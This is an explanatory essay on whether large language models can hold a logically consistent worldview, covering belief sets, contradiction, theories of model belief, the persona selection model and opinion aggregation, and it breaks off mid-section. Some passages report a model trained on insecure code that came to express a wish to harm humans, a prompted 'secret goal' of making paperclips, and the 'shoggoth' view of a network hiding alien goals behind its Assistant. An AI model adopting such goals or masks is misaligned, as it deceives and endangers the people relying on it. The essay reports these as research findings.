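# Can large language models hold a logically consistent worldview?

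## What is a consistent worldview, and what abilities does it take?

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and then produces its own. People ask these programs about medicine, history, law and morals, and the answers make many claims about the world and how people should act. Those claims are logically consistent if they could all be true together. Philosophers and logicians developed most of the vocabulary for discussing consistency before language models existed, when they were thinking about human believers and databases.

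### How a language model learns

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that predicting the text is the entire task at this stage. The model is therefore trained to predict a false sentence that appears often in the data, just as it is trained to predict a true one.

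Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. In one widely used technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers. Developers use the ratings to train a separate "reward model" that scores answers, then adjust the original model's weights so that its answers score higher. Raters can reward helpfulness, brevity or truthfulness, so post-training can select for qualities other than resemblance to the training text.

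A chain of thought is a passage in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, treats it as a way of wording the prompt, the text a user gives the model. Many developers now train their models to write such passages without being asked. The steps can help because the model predicts what comes next from the text so far, including the steps it has already written.

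### Belief sets and what follows from them

Here, a belief is a claim that a model tends to affirm and rely on, whether or not the model has a mind. A belief set is all the beliefs that a person or model holds at one time. A worldview is a belief set that covers facts, explanations and values, and that its holder uses to answer new questions. A memorised list of capital cities is a belief set, but it is too narrow to be a worldview.

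Beliefs commit their holder to further claims, called their logical consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Logical Consequence*, the premises are that only the rich will enrol if a university charges high fees, and that it does charge high fees. It follows that only the rich will enrol, because no situation could make both premises true and the conclusion false. An argument fails this test if there is even one counterexample, a case with true premises and a false conclusion. "All swans observed so far have been white, and Smoothy is a swan, so Smoothy is white" fails because Smoothy may be a black swan. The premises make the conclusion more likely but don't guarantee it, and logicians call such an argument inductive rather than deductive.

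A valid argument can have a false conclusion, but only if at least one of its premises is false. For example, if high fees come with generous scholarships and plenty of poor students enrol, the first premise is false.

The deductive closure of a set of claims is everything that follows logically from it. Closure always contains the claims one started with, and adding a claim never removes a consequence. The closure is also infinite: from "Paris is in France" follows "Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain", and so on without end. No person and no computer could write it all out. Most formal theories of how beliefs should change nevertheless assume a believer whose beliefs are already closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes such a believer as "logically omniscient" and the assumption as an unrealistic but useful idealisation. (Writers in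 that field reserve the term "belief set" for a closed set. The looser sense given above does not require closure.)

The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted the closed set in this idealisation as what people are *committed* to believing. This is far more than they actually believe, and their performance typically falls short of the commitment. The distinction applies fairly well to language models. A model falls short of a commitment when it affirms two premises and denies what follows from them. Merely never having produced some remote consequence is not a failure, though ideally the model would reach that consequence when a question calls for it.

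### Contradiction

A set of claims is consistent if all of them could be true together or, in terms of proof, if no contradiction follows from them. Hofweber and colleagues give an example of the simplest violation, which is believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. Real cases are usually less obvious, because the conflict appears only after some inference.

In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics and of most textbooks, any claim follows from a contradiction. To prove this, let A be "fish feel pain" and let B be any claim at all, such as "the Moon is made of cheese".

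1. A and not-A are both true. (This is the contradiction.)
2. Since A is true, "A or B" is true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.
3. Since "A or B" is true and A is false, B must be true.

Logicians call this result explosion. The derivation is usually named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis, but William of Soissons had found it in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996). Some logicians reject one of the derivation's steps and have built logics in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

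Explosion means that the deductive closure of an inconsistent set contains every sentence in the language, along with its denial. All inconsistent belief sets therefore have the same closure, and it contains no information. People who notice that two of their beliefs conflict do not go on to infer unrelated claims from them, and there is no reason to expect a language model to do so either. The practical harm, which is more modest, is that someone with inconsistent beliefs can argue for either answer to a question by choosing which of those beliefs to start from, and a listener who hears only one of the arguments may find nothing wrong with it.

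### Coherence and degrees of belief

Consistency is a weak requirement. "Paris is in France", "copper conducts electricity" and "whales are mammals" are consistent because they are unrelated. Coherence also requires claims to support each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* lists logical consistency, explanatory relations and inductive relations as the usual ingredients of coherence.

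Philosophers have disagreed about how strongly the beliefs in a coherent set must support one another. In the 1930s A. C. Ewing required each belief to follow logically from the others taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates the problem with this definition using a robbery case. John was at the scene, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. These three claims cohere, but none follows from the other two. C. I. Lewis's definition handles the case better because it requires only that each claim be more probable if the rest are true.

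In 1985, Laurence BonJour listed several criteria for coherence rather than a single test. A system of beliefs must be consistent to be coherent. It gains coherence from the number and strength of the inferential links between its beliefs, and loses coherence when it splits into unconnected subsystems or contains anomalies it cannot explain. BonJour said little about how to weigh these criteria when they conflict, and no agreed formula exists. A tester can therefore often establish beyond dispute that a language model has contradicted itself, but deciding whether one worldview is more coherent than another usually takes some judgement.

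Beliefs also vary in strength. A degree of belief is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the holder accepts a claim. Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the axioms of probability, which require, for example, that the degrees for a claim and its negation add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues present James Joyce's 1998 argument for coherence. It scores a set of degrees by adding up the squared distance of each from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower total is better. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to "fish feel pain" and 0.6 to "fish do not feel pain". The total is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52 whether or not fish feel pain. Giving 0.5 to each claim would have scored 0.50 in both cases. Joyce proved that for any degrees that violate the axioms, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are. The argument has force only if the holder's degrees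 of belief aim at accuracy, and whether a language model's do is open to dispute.

### Five claims about fish

The small example below illustrates what a consistent worldview would take. In it, an arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

- P: fish feel pain.
- P→W: if fish feel pain, sport fishing is wrong.
- ¬W: sport fishing is not wrong.
- N: pain requires a neocortex (the layered outer part of a mammal's brain).
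- N→¬P: if pain requires a neocortex, fish do not feel pain.

A thoughtful person could be drawn to each of these claims, and a language model's training text presumably contains all of them. Like a worldview, the five claims mix fact, explanation and value, but they cannot all be true.

To deal well with such a list, a model must be able to derive consequences, detect contradictions, find the maximal consistent subsets, and compare the resulting theories by how well they fit the data.

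Drawing consequences means moving from the claims one accepts to the claims they imply. W is not on the list, but anyone who accepts both P and P→W is committed to it. When asked about W, a model with this ability will either affirm it or withdraw one of the premises. In a real worldview the premises come up separately, perhaps one in a conversation about animal biology and the other in a conversation about ethics, and the model has to combine them unprompted.

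Detecting contradictions depends on the first ability. None of the five claims on the list is the negation of another, so a check that only looks for a sentence and its negation would find no problem. The conflict appears once someone works out what the claims imply. Checking every possible combination also takes a lot of computation. Hofweber and colleagues observe that even testing whether a set of statements built from "and", "or" and "not" can be true together is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

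Someone can know that a set of claims is inconsistent without knowing how to repair it. David Hume complained in 1740 that he could see his opinions conflicted but did not know how to correct them or make them consistent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* takes his complaint as a reason to look for ways of reasoning from inconsistent premises. One school of logicians recommends reasoning only from consistent parts of the set. The natural choice is a maximal consistent subset, which is a consistent part to which no other member of the set can be added without contradiction. The set {A, ¬A} has two of them, one containing only A and the other only ¬A. Finding the maximal consistent subsets of the fish claims takes some work, and each one is a small rival theory about fish, pain and fishing.

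The fourth ability is choosing among those rivals. Nicholas Rescher built a philosophical method on these last two steps in 1973. It starts with a collection of what he called truth-candidates, claims that each have something in their favour but may contradict one another. The method identifies the maximal consistent subsets of the collection and then accepts the most plausible one. Rescher's plausibility is not quite the same as fit to data, but his method also uses logic to find the options and something other than logic to choose among them.

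Consistency does not guarantee truth. A novel can be consistent from the first page to the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coherentism describes two standard objections to coherence theories along these lines. The isolation objection is that it is unclear how the internal fit of a system of beliefs could show anything about the world outside it. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system there are conceivably others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. Most coherence theorists have replied by giving a special role to beliefs that lie close to experience. For the fish claims, such evidence might include how injured fish behave and which brain structures are active when mammals are in pain. It is much less clear what would count as evidence for or against ¬W, a moral claim, and a model that handles P and N well could still have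 no good way of handling W.

### Three senses of consistency

People who call a language model "consistent" or "inconsistent" may be referring to how it reasons from premises in a prompt, whether its answers agree across separate prompts, or whether it has a settled view at all.

Tests of reasoning from given premises supply everything the model needs to answer. In one example from the survey by Cheng and colleagues, the premises are that metals conduct electricity, that anything made of iron is metal, and that nails are made of iron. The model must then decide whether "nails cannot conduct electricity" is true, false or unknown. It can reach the correct answer, "false", by linking the premises, regardless of what it would itself affirm about nails. Similarly, if a prompt gives N and N→¬P and asks what follows about fish, the right answer is "Fish do not feel pain." If the same model says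 in a fresh conversation that fish do feel pain, it has not contradicted itself, because its first answer reported what the premises implied and its second reported what it accepts.

A model that reasons well from premises it is given may still contradict itself across separate prompts. Cheng and colleagues cite Macaw, a question-answering model, which answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?" They also cite Meta's Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism. Each question was asked separately, so the model had no earlier answer to compare. Both models are years out of date, and the examples show the kind of error rather than how often current models make it.

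A model with a settled view on fish pain would give the same answer however the question was worded or styled, rely on that answer in related questions, and change it only for a reason. Consistent answers do not prove that a model has a settled view. A model that declined every question about animal minds would never contradict itself, but it would have no view about them. A settled view can also be inconsistent, since a model could affirm all five fish claims in every conversation.

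*GPT-3, belief, and consistency*, an essay from 2020, describes what the lack of a settled view looks like. It compares GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of that year, to a library. A library can hold two contradictory books without any problem, because it only stores them. Asking what the library believes is a mistake, since "nothing" and "everything" are equally good answers. Where the training text agreed, as on the words of "Jabberwocky", the author expected GPT-3 to agree with it. Where the text disagreed, the author expected style or chance to decide, so that a prompt written like a school science book would produce text about a round Earth and a prompt written like a flat-Earth tract would produce text about a flat one. These were expectations rather than experimental results, and a commenter asked for tests.

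Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, take a more favourable view, arguing that suitably trained language models hold logically consistent and probabilistically coherent degrees of belief and can revise them rationally in light of new evidence. Their evidence comes from experiments with versions of T5, a much earlier model, which they pretrained on carefully designed synthetic text. The results support the claim that a language model can do more than store what people have written. They leave open whether a model trained on ordinary text, in which people often disagree, has beliefs of its own that could be consistent.

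## Does a language model have beliefs, and whose beliefs are they?

Suppose an assistant says in one conversation that fish feel pain and denies it in another. A tester can record both answers without explaining them, but philosophers disagree about how to describe the result. The assistant may have been irrational, it may have accurately reproduced a disagreement among human writers, or the same program may have produced two characters with different opinions. The right description depends on whether language models have beliefs and, if they do, on whether those beliefs belong to the trained network, a character it plays, or a single conversation.

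### What a contradiction amounts to

Hofweber and colleagues define belief by its standard of correctness, which is truth. Someone who believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken if they aren't, but someone who only imagines it is not. During pretraining, the standard for a model's internal states is how well they help to predict text. A model may well build an accurate picture of the world because this helps it predict what people write, but an inaccurate picture would be better by this standard if it predicted the text better. They conclude that a pretrained model has no beliefs and is "arational". Like a toaster, it cannot violate the norms of rationality because they don't apply to it.

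Post-training that rewards truthfulness can change the standard a model is judged by. So can a camera that connects the model to its surroundings, or training text that developers select because it is true. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough, since the argument is about what the model's internal states are for. On this account, contradictory answers are a failing in an assistant trained to be truthful, but not in a pretrained model. Even in the assistant, the fault is hard to diagnose, because the assistant has also learned to reproduce text and a contradiction might come from doing that well.

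The argument has two weak points. First, as Hofweber's group point out, human raters reward what they take to be true, so the training may aim at human opinion rather than truth. Second, the argument relies on the claim that accuracy merely as a means to something else is not enough for belief. But natural selection presumably favoured accurate brains only because accuracy helped animals survive and reproduce. If people still have beliefs, the line between pretrained and post-trained models is not sharp enough to support the argument.

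The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, defending the view that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and use assumptions about how mental states depend on one another to work out what other mental states it must have. They also reject two common arguments against their view. The first is that a language model is "just" a text predictor. They reply that a description of how the program works doesn't show that it is only a text predictor, as "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" doesn't imply that he is only a basketball player. The second argument infers from poor performance that there is no mind, which they call the performance–existence fallacy. They point out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up,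 and adults remember events that never happened, yet no one concludes that they lack beliefs.

On this view, a model that contradicts itself is an irrational believer, like a person who does the same. The comparison works better for occasional contradictions than for pervasive ones. If a model's answers about fish varied at random with the wording of the question, saying that it has a belief about fish would not explain its answers.

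At the opposite extreme, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with the right kind of intention, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, a model that answers both "yes" and "no" to the same question cannot literally contradict itself, but a reader who trusted both answers would still end up with contradictory beliefs.

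In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to language models, setting aside whether they have minds. A system has a quasi-belief that fish feel pain if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes this. Interpretivist philosophers think belief is nothing more than that. Chalmers reports that most philosophers disagree, but both groups can use the term "quasi-belief". He admits that it takes little to have quasi-beliefs, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the size of the flat. He also considers the objection that language models are too unstable to have even these, and replies that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour. A model may still behave too erratically on some subjects to have any quasi-beliefs about them. If it said equally often that fish do and do not feel pain, it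 would have no quasi-belief on the question, rather than two conflicting ones.

In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, the blogger Congdon (2025) doubts that the core of persistent quasi-beliefs is large. Telling a model to act as a villain inverts its quasi-beliefs at once, and he thinks a state that changes so easily is better described as a prediction about what fits the context. He allows a few persistent exceptions, such as Claude models' support for animal welfare.

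His objection leads to the view that a language model only plays characters. Shanahan (2025), one of the researchers who developed this view, describes language models as able to adopt "an endless variety of personas if suitably prompted". A persona is a character with its own opinions and manner, and on the role-play view the opinions belong to the persona. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly treats talking to a chatbot as a form of make-believe. A novelist who writes an argument between an angler and a vegan has not contradicted herself, and by the same reasoning a model contradicts itself only if the same character makes both claims. This complicates testing, because a tester who rewords a question in the style of a campaign leaflet may have changed the character who answers.

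### Three ways to read off a belief

The simplest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it for a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

A second way uses the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens before it produces any text. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking "Is it the case that p?", where p is any claim, and adding up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more". Call the total as(p), and call the corresponding total for ways of dissenting ds(p). The model's degree of belief in p is then

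cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

The division removes evasive answers from the calculation. Suppose that, for "fish feel pain", a model assigns a probability of 0.45 to assent, 0.15 to dissent, and 0.40 to replies such as "I cannot address this". Its degree of belief is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. The definition allows incoherent results. If the same model assigned 0.30 to assent and 0.30 to dissent for "fish do not feel pain", its degree of belief would be 0.50, and the two degrees would add to 1.25 instead of 1. Hofweber's group count this against the model's rationality, not the definition. They leave hedged answers such as "I am quite sure" out of both totals so that a tester can check separately whether a model's stated confidence matches its degree of belief.

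The third way is to look inside the model. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes a sentence. They use sentences they know to be true or false for training, and then apply the probe to new ones. Probes might reveal what a model believes when it lies, whereas the token method covers only the beliefs that its answers reveal. But finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Hofweber's group make a similar point with animal tracks in snow, which carry information about the local wildlife although the snow knows nothing. Cappelen and Dever entirely reject using this kind of internal evidence to discover a model's mental states.

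The methods can disagree because they examine different stages of producing an answer. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) report a case in which even the text of one response gives conflicting readings. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its chain of thought, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself and apologised. A tester who recorded only the first word of the answer would conclude that the model rejects the sum. Marks et al. attribute the slip to a strong bias towards answering "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. Such a bias would distort any degree of belief calculated from "yes" and "no" tokens.

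A chain of thought does not directly show what a model believes either. In another example from Marks, Lindsey and Olah, testers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants and wrote the start of its chain of thought, a reminder not to reveal "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and then gave the user an innocuous answer. Marks, Lindsey and Olah find it extremely implausible that post-training had given the model this goal. The model probably completed the testers' sentence with a familiar goal from stories about dangerous AI.

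### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

If a model has a settled degree of belief about something, that one number should help predict its answers to many different questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result. Each area had 500 cases, and they asked the models 16 questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, and the other 13 required a decision, such as whether to vote a player out of the game.

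Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. In one version, the model was to act if the probability of an event was above 1/3. In another, failing to act when action was needed was twice as bad as acting needlessly. In a third, the model could take a bet that gained two points if the event occurred and lost one point if it did not. If the probability is p, the expected gain from the bet is 2p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/3. The second version has the same threshold, so a model that follows its instructions and has a settled degree of belief should make the same decision in all three.

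Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which every case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the language model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance of acting depends on z as follows:

logit Pr(act | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0.

Here logit(x) means ln(x/(1 − x)), and the fitting procedure estimates α and β separately for each question. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes action more likely. Some such restriction is essential, since a single number could encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it were flexible enough. They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest, on cases not used in the fitting.

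For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80 to 95 per cent of the comparisons correctly, where guessing would give 50, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The best models' answers to one request for a probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all their other answers combined, so asking these models directly works well in these areas. The wording of the decisions still affected weaker models, which often acted only at a higher probability if the action was a bet. Such effects were largely absent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder tested for them.

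This is good evidence that capable models have something that works like a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of it and still deny that "belief" is the right word. The results also provide little evidence about consistency between beliefs, because each z concerns a single unknown. None of the three areas tested involved moral opinions.

### Weights, persona or conversation

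Smolin and Wilder also compared different runs of the same model. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate chains of thought about each of 30 cases in every area, then asked for a probability five times after each chain. For a given case, about half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the chains. Two runs with the same weights and evidence can therefore reach different degrees of belief because they reasoned differently. Answers given after one chain still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less than answers given after the same chain. The weights seem to supply a shared leaning, and the text of the conversation moves the model away from it.

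Chalmers argues that the holder of the beliefs is a virtual entity tied to the memory of a single conversation. As Congdon summarises the argument, the weights cannot be the holder because they are only numbers and compute nothing by themselves, and no particular machine can be the holder because a service may move a conversation between machines. A commenter on the Substack newsletter pauldfr also favours individual conversations as the holders, and suspects that talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs to attribute to the whole model. On this view, opposite answers in separate chats come from two short-lived agents that disagree, so neither has contradicted itself. This may be a sound way to count agents, but it does not help the people who rely on them. A patient who receives incompatible answers about a safe dose in two separate chats still knows that at least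 one is wrong.

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026, attributes a language model's beliefs to a character. Predicting a speech or an online argument requires some model of what the speaker believes and wants, so a language model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining. Post-training then refines one of these, "the Assistant", and users mostly interact with it. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier writers, including Shanahan.

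Some of their evidence comes from training that had unexpectedly wide effects. After researchers trained models to use archaic names for birds, the models also began to claim that the United States has 38 states. Another model, trained to write insecure code, began to express a wish to harm humans. The proposed explanation is that training makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would have written the training examples. A person who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the country did have 38 states. A variant of the code experiment supports this explanation. When the user in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the wider change does not appear. The bird experiment is especially relevant to worldviews because the model's claims about an unrelated subject changed to fit the same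 period.

The persona selection model also accounts for some odd contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person. If the Assistant is built partly from human characters, it will sometimes make claims that fit a human and not an AI. The answer about 3 + 5 is harder to explain this way, since people rarely reverse themselves about simple sums. Marks, Lindsey and Olah guess that the language model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one that answers "No" because it suspects a trick question and one that is knowledgeable. The persona selection model is difficult to refute if it attributes humanlike behaviour to the character and everything else to the language model portraying it badly.

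They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the "operating system" view is that the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the "shoggoth" view (named after a fictional monster) is that the network has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. The intermediate "router" view is that the network pursues limited aims by choosing which persona to present. If the shoggoth view were correct, even a perfectly consistent Assistant would be little evidence of what the network itself would do.

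The observations so far do not settle the matter. Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, and it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. They take this as evidence against strong shoggoth views, because the network showed no goals of its own once the Assistant was absent. But in a coin-flip experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which heads meant a harmless task about dice and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water. It gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of this test, the underlying pretrained model typically stayed near 50 per cent. If beliefs spread in the same way, post-training changes more than the Assistant character.

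A separate objection, made by the blogger nostalgebraist in the essay *The Void*, is that the Assistant is too vague a character to have many beliefs. When developers first asked language models to write the lines of a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text contained almost nothing about what one was like. A short description and some examples of good behaviour left most of the character undefined, and later models filled the gaps partly from what people had written about earlier ones. If nothing in its training settles what the Assistant thinks about sport fishing, the model has to make up an answer in each conversation, and the answers may differ. Opposite answers would then be a sign that the Assistant had no belief about sport fishing.

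In *Humans Are Voids Too*, Kind (2025) replies that people are also less unified than they think. Improvising actors and people who change how they speak to suit their company both speak as a character they have chosen. This is a fair point about manner of speaking, but someone who talks differently to a barista and a judge usually holds the same opinions with both. Researchers could test the objection by training a pretrained model on the writings of a single person with well-documented opinions and checking whether it contradicts itself less than an ordinary assistant does.

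When asking about a language model's worldview, it is most useful to consider the beliefs of its default persona, the Assistant. Users meet the Assistant in every new conversation, and developers try to give it a stable character. This choice also means that some changes of answer don't count as contradictions, since an answer the model gives while playing a villain, for example, is not one of the Assistant's beliefs. But if a trivial rewording changes the answer while the model is still speaking as the Assistant, the Assistant has no settled view on the subject.

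### How steady are a model's opinions?

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, measured stability of this kind in older models, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o. They used GPT-4 to write questions about topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, and then checked the English versions by hand. The set had about 8,000 questions, counting translations, on more than 300 topics. They compared a model's answers across rewordings of a question, related questions on one topic, four languages, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Their score measures how much the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers change. It is 0 if they never change, and about 0.46 if the model switches completely between "supports" and "opposes".

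The large models did better than the researchers had expected. They were at least as consistent as 165 human participants, of whom 84 answered related questions and 81 answered rewordings. Post-trained models, like the participants, were more consistent on some topics than on others. Their answers were steady on women's rights and income inequality but not on euthanasia and religious freedom. Related questions can differ in substance, so a changed answer is not always a contradiction. For example, someone may think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal. Rewordings are a stricter test because they should keep the question's meaning. Among 657 controversial cases in English, the researchers found only three that changed the meaning, and they removed them.

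Pretrained models gave more consistent answers than their post-trained versions. The pretrained Llama 3 was about 60 per cent more consistent within topics than the assistant built from it, and its consistency varied little from one topic to another. This is a problem for anyone who treats consistent answers as the mark of belief but agrees with Hofweber's group that pretrained models have no beliefs. The scoring method may explain part of the difference. A model that always gave 50 per cent to "supports" and 50 per cent to "opposes" would receive a perfect score without favouring either side, whereas an assistant that strongly favours one side has more room to vary between answers.

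## Why would learning from many people's opinions produce contradictions?

*GPT-3, belief, and consistency* compares GPT-3 to a library, but a language model, unlike a library, has to answer questions. The essay predicts that when the model's sources conflict, style or chance will decide which one it follows. It contrasts this with Wikipedia, whose contributors also start from conflicting sources but do more research, argue, or write that there is no consensus. Readers would be surprised if Wikipedia showed them one version of an article 40 per cent of the time and a rival version the other 60 per cent. One commenter adds that a language model has built-in ways of choosing by context and at random, but no similar preference for noticing and resolving inconsistencies.

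A model can contradict itself because two people it learned from disagree and it repeats first one and then the other. It could also combine many people's opinions into a single set of answers that contradict one another, even if each person was consistent and the model gave the same answers every time.

### How consistent voters produce an inconsistent majority

Suppose three authors have opinions about P (fish feel pain), P→W (if fish feel pain, sport fishing is wrong) and W (sport fishing is wrong). Author A accepts all three. Author B accepts only P, and thinks fishing is fine even though it hurts the fish. Author C accepts only P→W, and thinks that fishing would be wrong if fish felt pain, but that they don't feel it.

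| | P | P→W | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | yes | yes | yes |
| Author B | yes | no | no |
| Author C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even if each author is consistent, the views that most authors accept can contradict one another. For example, one majority might accept that fish feel pain, another that fishing is wrong if fish feel pain, and a third that fishing is not wrong. Philosophers call this result the discursive dilemma.

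Majority opinions can be inconsistent only when the claims include a minimal inconsistent set of three or more, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent when any one claim is removed. P, P→W and ¬W form such a set. Two contradictory claims can't both win a majority, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who would have had to accept both claims. With three claims, every two majorities still overlap, but there may be nobody who belongs to all three. In the table, A belongs to the majorities for P and P→W, B to those for P and ¬W, and C to those for P→W and ¬W.

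The problem gets worse as the sets get larger. A consistent person must reject at least one claim in a minimal inconsistent set, so if the set has k claims, their average support can't exceed (k − 1)/k. This limit is one half for two claims, two thirds for three and nine tenths for ten, so consistent people could give 90 per cent support to each of ten claims that cannot all be true. A worldview contains many long arguments, and a model that adopted the popular view at each step could end up with a conclusion that most people reject.

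### Training models on simulated authors

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, tested whether language models combine opinions in this way, using simulated authors whose opinions they knew exactly. The simulated authors wrote in an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which can be read as "is taller than" and "is shorter than" among tennis players. Each author ranked some of the players by height, believed every comparison that followed from the ranking, and had no opinion about the other players. Each author's texts contained only comparisons that the author believed, often arranged as arguments, such as "player 2 is taller than player 1, player 9 is shorter than player 1, so player 2 is taller than player 9."

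Betz and Richardson created 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. The authors in a society agreed on how to rank anywhere from none to three quarters of the players. In half of the societies, authors could compare only players they ranked fairly close together, so readers would have to infer the other comparisons. Each society produced about 100,000 texts, and Betz and Richardson trained a T5 model from scratch on each society's texts.

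To measure a model's degree of belief, the researchers hid the relation in a sentence and recorded the probability the model gave to "is taller than". They compared this with the vote ratio, an average over all authors that counted acceptance of the comparison as 1, rejection as 0, and silence as 0.5. When more than two thirds of the authors could express an opinion, the typical gap (root-mean-square difference) between the model's probability and the vote ratio was only 0.10 to 0.15. For comparisons that no author could express, the gap was 0.34 to 0.44. The vote ratio for those comparisons is 0.5 by definition, so the models were often confident about comparisons that never appeared in their training text. Some of this confidence may have come from inference.

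Betz and Richardson then looked for contradictions in trios of comparisons that cannot all be true, such as "Ann is taller than Bea", "Bea is taller than Cat" and "Cat is taller than Ann". A model should reject at least one of the three. Some models violated as many as one in five of these constraints. Models with more violations also tended to come from societies with more violations in their vote ratios (correlation 0.54). They conclude that the models inherited the inconsistency from the voting, because they see no other explanation.

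The correlation of 0.54 means that the votes account for about 29 per cent of the variation between models, and it may have another explanation. Betz and Richardson remark that a diverse set of texts is harder to memorise consistently. If authors disagree a lot, their votes will contain more conflicts and the model will also learn less well, so both kinds of inconsistency could rise without one causing the other. The close match between degrees of belief and vote ratios is better evidence that the models were averaging opinions.

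These models also differ greatly from an assistant. The artificial language has no words for "if", "all" or "probably", and every author contributed the same number of texts, whereas a few people write much of what appears online about some subjects. The players in the simulation also had no true heights, so a model could learn only who had said what. Real authors write about a shared world, and people who disagree about whether fish feel pain agree about most other facts. If true claims are all connected, as some defenders of consistency argue, then learning the facts, as well as how common each opinion is, should help a model predict real text.

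DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a plain-language summary of this research, describes the views a model picks up in pretraining as "hearsay" and presents the experiments as confirming that large language models form their first judgements by aggregating people's opinions. Betz and Richardson are more careful in the original paper and leave open how much of the inconsistency in models like GPT-3 comes from this source. One of their examples suggests that some of it has another source. Answers from XLM-RoBERTa, a 2019 model, put Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. People don't disagree about whether Paris is north of Warsaw, so aggregating their opinions could hardly have produced that answer, and the model probably just lacked the information.

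### The averages are consistent until someone rounds them

In the three-author example, P and P→W each have a vote ratio of 2/3, and W has a vote ratio of 1/3. These ratios are coherent as probabilities. Each author's opinions describe one way the world might be. If each description has a probability of 1/3, the probability of a claim is the total for the descriptions in which it is true, which equals its vote ratio. The same construction works for any number of authors, provided that each is consistent and judges every claim.

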